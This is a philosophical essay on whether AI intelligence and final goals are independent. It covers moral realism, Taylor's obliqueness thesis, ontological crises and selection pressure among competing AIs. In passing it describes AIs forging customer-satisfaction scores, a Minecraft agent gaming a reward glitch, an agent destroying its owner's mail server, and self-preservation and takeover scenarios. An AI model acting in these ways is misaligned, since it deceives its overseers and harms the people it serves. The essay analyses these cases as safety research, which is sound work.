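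Hume accepted that knowledge can change what people want. Somebody who wants to drink a glass of what he thinks is gin will stop wanting to when he learns that it contains petrol. He still wants gin, so the knowledge has changed an instrumental goal, drinking from that glass, but not the goal behind it. The question for AI is whether knowledge can change a final goal.

People who write about superintelligence mostly side with Hume, but most philosophers do not. In the PhilPapers survey, 31% lean towards a Humean view of practical reason, 19% towards a Kantian one and 39% towards an Aristotelian one, which holds that practical reason is directed at what is good.

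A realist who rejects Hume's view can argue from Parfit's example of a man who does not mind agony if it will fall on a Tuesday. If the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and he would start to mind. On this argument, a mind far beyond ours would see just as clearly that suffering is bad and that covering the world with paperclips is pointless. The realist would find it odd if such a mind reasoned superbly about physics, law and human psychology but went wrong about morality.

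The usual reply is that a superintelligence's moral reasoning would not be mistaken. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what it ought to do, yet not care about doing it.

A superintelligence could also know what its makers meant and not care. Suppose a company trains an AI to raise its customer satisfaction scores, and the AI comes to want high scores for their own sake. It may understand that the company wanted satisfied customers. That understanding would help it forge the scores without anyone noticing, but would give it no reason to stop forging them.

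People easily overlook this distinction. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people consistently infer from a machine's intelligence that it is both competent at moral reasoning and motivated to be moral. So the fact that many people find moral convergence natural is not much evidence for it.

### Does the risk argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who give this reply are trying to have it both ways. They reduce the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction to two premises:

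1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would escape human control because it had general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal an agent has been given. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

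Müller and Cannon then ask whether the argument would work if "intelligence" meant instrumental intelligence throughout. A chess program plays far better than any human, but it endangers nobody because it cannot consider anything outside the board. Omohundro imagined a more dangerous chess machine, which steps back from the game and realises that it would win more often if it had more computing power and weaker opponents. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If an AI can step back far enough to be dangerous, they see no reason it could not step back a little further and ask whether winning at chess is worth doing.

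The second premise is doubtful if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. Humans have general intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imagined descendant of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not seem to expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think this limit on what it could realise is arbitrary, but they accept that a purely instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

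Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which an AI might fail to correct a bad goal, and he considers each:

- The AI cannot reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that humans can do.
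- It can reflect on them but does not. He expects it to think about its instrumental goals often and about its final goal sometimes. How often is an open question, and the answer may depend on how people design it.
- It reflects on its final goal but does not revise it. This is what he expects in nearly all cases.
- It revises its goals but does not act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because by an AI's goals he just means whatever it acts to achieve.

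The dispute is about whether reflection would lead a superintelligence to revise its goals. Häggström expects a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal even if it wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. His exceptions involve other agents, such as a stronger AI that offers the maximiser 10^17 paperclips to change its goal.

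The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, it had never been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits this answer is a little circular, because it assumes an AI can have the kind of stable final goal he is defending.

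In the Go example, Häggström separates being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought a human can, but its greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is not better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine can see which action is better, but Häggström expects it to react with "Yes, but so what".

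Häggström seems right that an agent can have a general ability to examine its goals and still judge them by the goals it already has, so the idea of a dangerous superintelligence that does not care about morality is not contradictory. But his reply assumes that the AI has one definite final goal, which governs even how it reflects on its goals. Humans do not obviously work like that. Häggström thinks we change our goals because we are confused about what we want, and Dung suggests that our real final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. Neither suggestion shows that an AI would be more single-minded than we are.

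### Could moral truths motivate by themselves?

Häggström agrees that most of his argument would fail if there were an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and, once it knew it, would be compelled to follow. He calls this possibility the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

The idea that a superintelligence would be compelled to follow morality is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. Externalists think you can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. In the PhilPapers results, 41% lean towards internalism and 39% towards externalism. If opinions about realism and internalism were independent, about a quarter of philosophers would accept both (0.62 × 0.41 ≈ 0.25). The real share is probably smaller, since realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than other philosophers to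 be externalists. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or accept that other motives can outweigh these judgements.

Dung argues that even the strongest internalism offers no reassurance about how a superintelligence would behave. Imagine a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but never feels any pull to follow it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, but they deny that she is making moral judgements, because she uses moral words without meaning them or lacks the concepts. They can say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not predict that intelligent beings will behave well.

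A realist might reply that a machine that cannot make real moral judgements lacks some knowledge, so it is not fully superintelligent. That may be true, but the machine could be just as powerful without this knowledge, because it would not need it to do physics, plan a war or persuade people.

The philosopher Peter Railton has a more promising argument. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, developers could not easily remove an AI's moral responsiveness without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung answers that being able to reason about morality does not make an agent care about it. This reply is incomplete if "responding" includes acting on what one notices. Railton's suggestion would then be a claim about how minds learn,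 and it could be true of most superintelligences even if an amoral one is possible.

Reflection might also lead AIs to several different final goals. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's final goal as a point that can move through the space of all goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right about where goals can settle, the point could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it always ends at the one true morality. A possibility between these two is that there are a limited number of points where it could settle. Which one an AI reached would then depend on where it started, so its designers would have to start it near a good one.

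### How close would moral truth be to human values?

If a superintelligence found the moral truth and acted on it, whether people liked the result would depend on which moral theory is true. Theories that sound similar can have opposite implications.

Suppose a superintelligence has to choose between two populations, with welfare measured on an illustrative scale. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at 50 is excellent.

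| Option | Lives | Welfare per life | Total welfare | Total after subtracting 5 per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | −4,000,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 45,000 |

On the total view, the population with more total welfare is better, so A is better by a wide margin. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. With a threshold of 5, each life in A counts as 1 − 5 = −4 and each life in B as 50 − 5 = 45, so B is better.

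If the total view is true, an AI with a galaxy to fill might choose lives that are barely worth living, which someone who believes in a critical level of 5 would think worse than leaving the galaxy empty. If the critical-level view is true, the AI would prefer nobody at all to the million people in A, even though their lives are worth living. Someone who holds the total view would find that monstrous. Both views start from the familiar idea that it matters how well people's lives go, so the AI could horrify people without having any alien concepts or wants. A small change to the theory is enough, because in this example B becomes better than A once the critical level rises above about 0.95.

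Philosophers are far from agreeing on ethics in general. In the PhilPapers survey, 32% lean towards deontology (roughly, ethics based on duties), 31% towards consequentialism and 37% towards virtue ethics, so whichever of these is true, most philosophers do not currently lean towards it.

In daily life, people agree about much more than this. Nearly everyone wants people to be healthy, prosperous and free. Forethought argues that this agreement is weak evidence that people would agree in a future with far more powerful technology, because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for, and those who wanted similar things before may then want very different things. Someone who values only pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which would look bad to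 someone who values satisfying preferences.

Forethought expects that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would strike most people as very weird or even alien. Its milder example is the shift to smaller families over the past two centuries, which on the total view has arguably been an enormous loss, though few people today think of it as a moral disaster. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy.

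The true morality might leave little room for humans. Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only good. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would use their matter too. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to us and turn the other hundred billion or so galaxies into hedonium. But Häggström points out that people could impose such a compromise only if the moral truth did not fully control the AI's actions.

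A work published by Oxford University Press describes a similar danger from AIs designed to be friendly. They might need to be rational agents to understand what helps or harms us, and if the Kantians are right, rational agents converge on the same morality. While trying to understand why the universe exists, they might discover a cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant and reluctantly set us aside to pursue it, in which case we would have been safer with a less thoughtful machine.

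An AI could also drop particular human values one at a time. Dale and Saad imagine a system that learns to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from our tribal tendencies. It might then reject the special importance people give to friends and family for the same reason.

An optimist's best reply is that human intuitions are our main evidence about morality. If they were wildly wrong, we would have little reason to believe in moral truths at all, so anyone who believes in such truths should expect them to be fairly close to what people already think. This seems reasonable for familiar cases such as torture or broken promises. It is less convincing where intuitions conflict, as they do about how many people should exist, and a superintelligence in charge of the future would have to answer many such questions. Another reply, which gives up the hope for a human-centred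 handover, is that we should accept our extinction if morality really requires it. Dung thinks that we probably ought not to resist in that case.

The hope for moral convergence also contains a tension. The more moral truth depends on human attitudes, the more reason there is to expect it to match them, but the less reason a machine without those attitudes has to follow it.

The two weakest claims are therefore that knowing the moral truth would move a superintelligence to act, and that this truth is close to human values. Developers might be able to supply the motive by training an AI to want whatever is best, even before anyone knows what that is. Proposals to hand over to morally reflective AIs depend on something like this. But training couldn't bring the moral truth closer to human values. If people would find that truth appalling, an AI with a stronger desire to be moral would be more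 likely to act on it.

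## Can intelligence and goals be separated in minds that can be built?

Even if a superintelligence would not reason its way to a human morality, becoming more intelligent might change its goals for other reasons. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thinks it would, because in her view beliefs and values are so mixed together in any mind people could realistically build that nobody could improve the beliefs without changing the values at least slightly.

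### Orthogonal, diagonal and oblique goals

Taylor compares three views of how an agent's final goals depend on its intelligence. If goals are orthogonal to intelligence, a paperclip maximiser still wants paperclips after becoming a thousand times more intelligent. If they are diagonal, they converge on one point as intelligence grows, so a paperclip maximiser and a charity's AI would eventually want the same thing. Taylor takes the word "diagonal" from Nick Land but defines it herself. If goals are oblique, they shift as intelligence grows but do not converge, so the two AIs' goals would both change but remain different from each other.

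Taylor defends the oblique view, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. She sees little reason to believe in the diagonal, since the mathematics of rational choice allows almost any utility function, but she mostly argues against strong orthogonality. She offers no proof and notes that her opponents have no rigorous one either. Her rough guess is that goals lie three degrees from the diagonal, which would mean that they nearly converge, while one reader guessed sixty degrees. She admits it is unclear what question her number answers.

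One of her arguments is that becoming more intelligent would change what an agent wants. No real agent can be perfectly rational, because working out the best action in a complicated world takes too much computation, and a less intelligent agent will have inconsistent preferences. It might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it would have spent three pennies to get back the drink it started with. A more intelligent agent would notice the inconsistency and change its preferences to remove it.

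This limits the form of an intelligent agent's preferences, but hardly limits their content. The agent has to give up one of its three preferences to break the cycle, and consistency does not determine which. That fits Taylor's picture of goals that change without converging. But a paperclip maximiser's preferences contain no such cycle, and the argument gives no reason to think that an already consistent goal would change.

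### Where belief ends and value begins

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that minds that are very good at predicting the world tend to make similar predictions, because there is only one world to check them against, but that minds that are very good at steering the world often won't steer it toward the same outcome. In Taylor's terms, they think beliefs are diagonal and goals are orthogonal.

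Taylor doubts that minds divide neatly into intelligence and goals, and a small example helps to explain why. An agent has to choose between two actions before it knows the weather. Action A is worth 6 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Action B is worth 4 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. The agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. A second agent thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares half as much about anything it gets in the rain.

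| | Chance of rain | Value of A's payoff in rain | Value of B's payoff in the dry | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Second agent | 2/3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |

Both agents choose A and value it one and a half times as highly as B. They would also rank any other pair of actions the same way, because each probability multiplied by its payoff, and therefore every expected value, is two-thirds as large for the second agent as for the first. For example, an action that paid 2.5 in any weather would be worth 2.5 to the first agent and 1.67 to the second, and both would rank it between A and B.

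Nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching what they do, even if the agents were paid for accurate forecasts. The second agent thinks the chance of rain is two-thirds, but it cares half as much about money it receives when it rains, so by its own standards it does best to announce one-half, as the first agent does. An agent's behaviour alone therefore does not determine how to separate its beliefs from its values.

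Taylor infers that if greater intelligence changes an agent's beliefs, it probably changes its values too, because an observer could attribute much of the agent's behaviour to either. She considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency. It is especially weak if a programmer wrote separate modules for probabilities and payoffs, because anyone could read the code and tell them apart, even though the behaviour fits other descriptions. The argument is stronger for neural networks, because nobody writes such modules into them and training may not produce any.

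Yudkowsky's argument about aliens who pay for paperclips uses the same duality. Readers find it hard to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so he asks them to imagine believing that paperclips bring wealth. Taylor accepts the example but points out that people with this belief would revise it as they learned more. They would reconsider which aliens were honest and what the aliens would count as a paperclip, so their behaviour would shift as they became more intelligent. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would not have to worry about the aliens' honesty, although it would still have to decide what counts as a paperclip.

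Her most technical argument concerns beliefs that evidence never settles. Logical induction, a method that researchers at MIRI devised for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, works like a betting market. Computer programs bet on statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the market price of a statement serves as its probability. Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so bets on them never pay out. The programs keep adjusting the prices of these statements for a long time to bring them into line with related statements, and where the prices end up can depend on how the market started. If a designer used such statements to represent how good outcomes are, agents would revise their values as they thought further, but they would not all arrive at the same ones.

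That is what oblique goals would look like. But a designer who wanted a fixed goal would have no reason to store it in a market that keeps revising it. Taylor replies that attempts to keep goals and intelligence apart have a poor record. Researchers who analyse idealised designs that search through vast numbers of programs often find that the search could turn up a program with its own goals, which then takes over the system. Another reader answered that a capable agent could build itself something like an immune system against this. Nobody has shown that such a defence would work, but a few failed designs do not show that it is impossible.

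Decision theory can also allow for values that develop. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend a standard framework so that an agent can refine its values as well as its beliefs. A classic theorem shows that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning something for free before it decides, and they prove a counterpart for refining values. They also find that when several agents refine their values together, games in which one side's gain is the other's loss typically become games in which both can gain. Unlike Gandhi with the murder pill, such an agent would have a reason to let its values change. But it would start from its existing values, and the theorem does not imply that a paperclip maximiser would end up caring about people.

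### When the categories change

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new picture of the world in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all, it has to work out what it was trying to do.

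One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors report, since the sensors stay the same when the physics changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with the signal. He prefers to translate the goal. Suppose the utility function U scores every state in the old ontology. If a map φ takes each state s in the new ontology to the old state it most resembles, or to a mixture of old states, the agent can score s as

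U(φ(s))

De Blanc then looks for the map that makes the two ontologies' predictions about what the agent will observe and what its actions will do match as closely as possible.

De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searches for a good map from random starting points and finds several that no small change would improve. In the best of ten runs, the map matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end.

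The ends are easy cases because the agent can see when it has reached them. Suppose it had wanted to stand in the third place instead. In the old corridor, that place was both third from the left and next to the right-hand end, but in the new one these are different places. De Blanc's best map treats the new fourth place as the old third, and the new third place as an even mixture of the old second and third, so the agent would go to the fourth place. Anyone who had meant "third from the left" would think it had gone to the wrong place, and no fact about the corridor determines who is right.

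De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large ontologies. Taylor, who has also worked on the problem, doubts that it has a satisfactory solution. In the best case, the new ontology would only add detail to the old one, like adding furniture to a map of a house, but changes in physics have not been like that, so any translation has to distort something. An agent could choose the translation that distorts least, but somebody has to decide how to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks that choice is more like a preference than a matter of rationality.

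She concludes that intelligence and goals are connected, because more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies, and the goals an agent can naturally have depend on its ontology. She suspects that "paperclip" is a natural category mainly for minds of roughly human intelligence, and that a much more intelligent mind would find it an awkward way to divide up the world.

A goal about people could face the same problem. Suppose a superintelligence wants every person to stay alive, and later learns to scan brains and run them as software. If a person is a living body, a scan that destroys the body kills her. If a person is a pattern of thoughts and memories, the same scan may save her life, and switching off one of ten identical copies harms nobody. If every running copy is a person, switching one off kills someone. The designers never had to choose between these definitions, because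 everyone they had encountered had one body and one mind.

A reader told Taylor that there might still be a general method for carrying goals from any ontology to any other, and that her failure to find one was weak evidence that none exists. People have also kept most of their goals through several revolutions in physics. They still want chairs and know what a chair is, though chairs do not appear in quantum mechanics. Translation seems to go wrong mainly in borderline cases. A paperclip maximiser would probably do much the same harm under any sensible definition of a paperclip. Borderline cases would matter more for a superintelligence that cared about people, because new technology would create many of them and people would care a great deal how it decided them.

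Bostrom allowed that a simple agent may be unable to hold a complex goal. *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, an essay from 2026, gives the example of a worm that cannot want a nice job. It adds that greater intelligence never fully removes this limit, because an agent is always smaller than the world it lives in and some concepts will be too large to fit. But any superintelligence could easily understand paperclips and human welfare.

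### Goals that make learning easier

In 2026 Taylor argued, more practically and without relying on the puzzles about human morality, that orthogonality can fail relative to an architecture, meaning a particular way of building and training minds. Her example is the video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and can eventually fight a dragon. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train agents to beat the game. Rewarding them only for winning expresses the goal exactly, but it fails in practice because a beginner almost never wins by accident and so gets nothing to learn from. Agents do better if the developer rewards them for exploring and collecting resources. Such an agent is misaligned, because it has goals the developer doesn't ultimately care about, but it is much more likely to win.

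The experimental evidence supports her claim about training from scratch. *ARM-FM* (2025) describes a test in Craftium, an open-source world modelled on Minecraft, where an agent had to find wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. A standard learning algorithm made negligible progress when only the diamond was rewarded, but consistently learned the whole sequence when the steps along the way were rewarded too. A well-known Minecraft competition also gives agents points for logs, planks, pickaxes and iron as well as for the diamond, according to *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026).

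The extra rewards can also become ends in themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that used a glitch to collect the reward for making a crafting table without producing a table it could use. An agent that wanted the table only as a step towards a diamond would have had no reason to do that.

Taylor sees a similar problem in evolution. Animals want food, sex and safety, even though wanting to spread their genes would seem to be the most direct route to having many descendants. Food, sex and safety are easier to pursue from one hour to the next, and pursuing them usually leads to descendants. She suggests that hardly any real architecture is orthogonal, because for nearly every architecture some goals will be "especially smart" and make the agents that have them more capable. She grants that some architecture might be orthogonal, but thinks we would learn little from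 it about the minds that actually exist.

Limits on planning may explain much of this effect. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes work by Sorg and colleagues on the optimal reward problem. An agent that cannot see or plan far enough may perform a task better if it pursues a different reward from the one that defines the task. If the second reward compensates for poor planning, it should matter less as planning improves. An agent that can work out that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and that the pickaxe requires wood, does not need a separate reward for collecting wood.

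Minecraft now provides another test of this. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four general-purpose AI agents, none of them built for Minecraft, entered a new world with a single instruction to defeat the dragon. They controlled their players by writing thousands of programs, coordinated through the game's chat, and won after about 27 hours and hundreds of failures. To win, they had to gather materials in one dimension of the game, collect rare items in another, find an underground stronghold and destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon.

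Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a better way to store and search its experience. The agent then mined a diamond from scratch in every attempt and reached 16 of the 24 milestones on the way to the dragon, compared with an average of 12.7 for the best rival memory system. Better memory improved its performance without any change to its assigned task.

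These results suggest that a good enough planner can adopt useful subgoals without first learning to value them. But they do not refute Taylor's point about training. Gemini and GPT-6 Astra already had general skills from earlier training, rather than learning Minecraft from scratch through a reward for killing the dragon. That earlier training may also have given them lasting habits, such as persistence or curiosity, that were not in their instructions. Taylor's example is therefore evidence against the claim that all goals are equally easy to train into an agent directly, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a developer could train a capable planner in some other way and then give it an arbitrary goal.

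### An explosion of possibilities

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, goes further than Taylor and argues that an intelligence with separate values could barely function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the frame problem, the problem of deciding what matters in a situation without examining everything that might. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. Heylighen assumes a game of about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible versions, and no computer could score every option in either case.

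Animals' values direct their attention. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it considers the berry's other effects. Heylighen thinks values filter all perception and thought in this way, and that intelligence and values evolved together in living things. A machine whose only value was a utility function for paperclips would have no such filters. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and every human being, and then how its solutions might interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to prevent termite damage would create a rust problem. He concludes that a realistic utility function is "physically uncomputable", and that an AI that tried only to maximise one would almost certainly never gain enough power to threaten humanity.

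He is right that exhaustive search is impossible and that any intelligent agent needs filters. A player who looks six moves ahead and considers all 30 options each time has to examine 729 million sequences. Considering only the three most promising options each time reduces that to 729.

But a filter can come from the goal itself. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results of its games. It became far stronger than any human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. It learned which positions tend to lead to a win and concentrated on those, so its filter came entirely from the goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser could in principle learn what is relevant to making paperclips in the same way. It also needs only a better plan than its opponents', not the best possible one, just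 as generals win wars without listing every obstacle.

Heylighen can answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules. He thinks extra computing power helps much less in open-ended settings, where the future is uncertain and reliable information is scarce. He explains the success of language models by saying that they learn human values along with human knowledge, and so consider only continuations that people would find plausible. The Minecraft run fits this explanation up to a point, since Gemini's sense of what to try next presumably came largely from human writing. But a single fixed goal did not paralyse the agents, even over 27 hours in an open-ended game. An agent can also know what is relevant to a goal without approving of the goal, just as a swindler has to know what matters to his victims.

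Present agents sometimes fail in the way the frame problem would suggest. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an agent trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner destroyed its own mail server, apparently without realising that its owner would lose the use of it too. The paper compares this to the frame problem because the agent did not understand how its action would affect the wider system. The case supports Heylighen's view that seeing what is relevant is hard. It supports his claim that the frame problem makes AI safe less well, because the agent, although it ran on a model trained on human text, overlooked an important possibility and took drastic action rather than getting stuck considering endless ones.

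### Which way do the goals move?

None of these arguments refutes weak orthogonality. Taylor accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser is probably possible, and her arguments mostly concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are natural or likely. Heylighen challenges the possibility of such an agent, but he shows only that it could not calculate everything. The strong form is harder to defend, because some goals are harder to train directly than others, and a goal may need reinterpreting as the agent learns more. The argument from arbitrary goals therefore has to allow that a superintelligence may not keep exactly the goal it began with.

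None of this brings an agent's goals closer to human ones. Greater consistency removes contradictions from whatever the agent already wants. A new ontology forces it to reinterpret its goal, and the new meaning could be further from what people wanted. Rewards that help it learn may leave it wanting to explore and gather resources, and both could easily conflict with human interests. Even lumpenspace, who rejects strong orthogonality more firmly than Taylor does, writes in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* that this gives "no guarantee of human compatibility".

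The same movement would affect an AI that started with good human values. Taylor thinks a superintelligence cannot be aligned with the values humans have now, because those values would not survive such a large increase in intelligence. She advises people to think about modest increases in intelligence and not to expect their preferences to reach into the distant future. A reader objected that if superintelligences do not all end up with the same values, their starting values still matter a great deal. Taylor replied that the starting values matter less than people suppose, because their influence is weaker and is changed in translation.

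The reader seems right that starting points matter if goals are oblique. Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition already assumed that human values would change as people learned more, but people would accept only some of those changes. They might be glad if an AI that cared about people came to care about animals too, and horrified if it decided that people with bodies were a wasteful way of storing minds.

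## Would competition weed out goals that do not serve capability?

A goal can disappear even if every AI keeps the goal it started with. If AIs with one goal multiply faster than AIs with another, the slower kind may end up as a tiny minority. The argument from drift depends heavily on this process.

### What selection needs

For selection to occur, the members of a population must differ, copies must resemble their originals, and some of the differences must affect how many copies there are later. Populations without genes, including non-living ones, can meet these conditions.

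AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. Models differ in skill and character. Developers build new models from the code, data and outputs of older ones, so many traits carry over. They keep running the models that customers want and retire the rest. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made an early case that natural selection applies to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between companies and between armed forces would produce AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

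For now, AI models spread mostly because customers and developers like them, and these people have little reason to prefer one whose goal is intelligence for its own sake. The argument from drift applies mainly to a later stage, when AIs control resources and decide for themselves what to copy.

### A test of stability

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price devised a test of whether a common trait can resist a rare one, based on the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* dates the idea to a chapter Maynard Smith published in 1972, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* reports that he gave Price the credit for it.

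Let E(X, Y) be the average payoff to X when it meets Y. A common type I is stable against a rare type J if

E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or if

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

While J is rare, almost every AI's opponent is an I, so each type's success depends mainly on how well it does against I. Meetings with J matter only if the two types do equally well against I. A type is evolutionarily stable if it wins this comparison against every alternative that might arise.

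I and J could be two kinds of AI with different final goals, and E could be the computing power that an AI gains from a contest and can use to run more copies of itself. Suppose AIs compete in pairs for contracts worth 200 units of computing power. A "humane" AI puts a little of its effort into things people value, and a "lean" AI puts all of its effort into winning.

| | Against a humane AI | Against a lean AI |
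|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a humane AI | 100 | 99 |
| Payoff to a lean AI | 101 | 100 |

The humane type is not stable, because humane AIs get 100 from one another but a lean newcomer gets 101 from them. The lean type is stable, because a humane newcomer would get only 99 while the lean AIs get 100. When the lean type takes over, the AIs gain nothing overall, since each still gets 100, and nobody provides the things that people valued any more.

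The result depends on the payoffs, which can change while the goals stay the same. If customers liked humane AIs enough to pay them two extra units per contest, a humane AI would get 102 against another humane AI, while a lean newcomer would get 101. The humane type would then be stable, and could spread even if it started rare.

### How small advantages compound

If one type leaves slightly more copies than another in every round, the odds between them multiply by the same factor each time. Let p be the share of the population that is lean, so that the odds are p / (1 − p). If lean AIs have an advantage s, then after n rounds

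odds after n rounds = starting odds × (1 + s)^n

In the example, s is about 0.01, because a lean AI gets about 101 units for every 100 that a humane one gets. If 1% of AIs are lean at first, the odds are 1 to 99. For lean AIs to reach 99%, the odds have to become 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times higher. That takes

ln(9,801) / ln(1.01) ≈ 924 rounds

They reach half the population after about 462 rounds. Going from 1% to 99% would take them 97 rounds if their advantage were ten times larger, and about 9,200 if it were ten times smaller.

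How long this takes depends on how quickly the competitors reproduce. If each round lasted a human generation of 25 years, 924 rounds would take about 23,000 years. For software that is copied or deleted every day according to how well it did, the same number of rounds would take two and a half years. If AIs competed that often, an advantage too small for anyone to notice could determine within a few years which of them exist.

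The formula assumes that the same AIs have the advantage in every round. If lean AIs gained 1% in one round and lost 1% in the next, the odds would be multiplied by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 and would hardly change. Predicting which goal will win in the long run therefore requires finding one that helps in nearly every environment.

### Nick Land's answer

Nick Land thinks that goal is intelligence. He set out his view of AI mostly in blog posts. In *On Nick Land*, Wark (2017) calls him one of the most controversial theorists that readers ask about. Land is openly hostile to democracy, but readers can judge his argument about intelligence separately.

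Land starts from instrumental convergence. His opponents call the drives it describes, such as self-preservation, "Omohundro drives" after Steve Omohundro, and treat them only as means. In a reply that the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land writes that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" and that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental ..."

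Hypertrophy is overgrowth, as when a muscle swells with use. A "terminal value" is a final goal. Land claims that everything creatures now want for its own sake began as a means to something else. Parents who loved their children raised more of them, so people came to love their children without any thought of spreading genes. Land considers intelligence the greatest of these means, because it improves all the others. An AI that keeps improving its own intelligence should therefore outcompete one that some other goal holds back.

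Land also has a version of the story about Gandhi and the pill, in which the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing it is self-defeating, because it means trusting something other than intelligence to work out what is right. In any case, he expects those who take such pills to beat those who don't. But Gandhi could look for a way to become more intelligent that puts his values at less risk, or think first about which changes he would regret. And even if the people who took the pill would win, that would not make it wise to take it.

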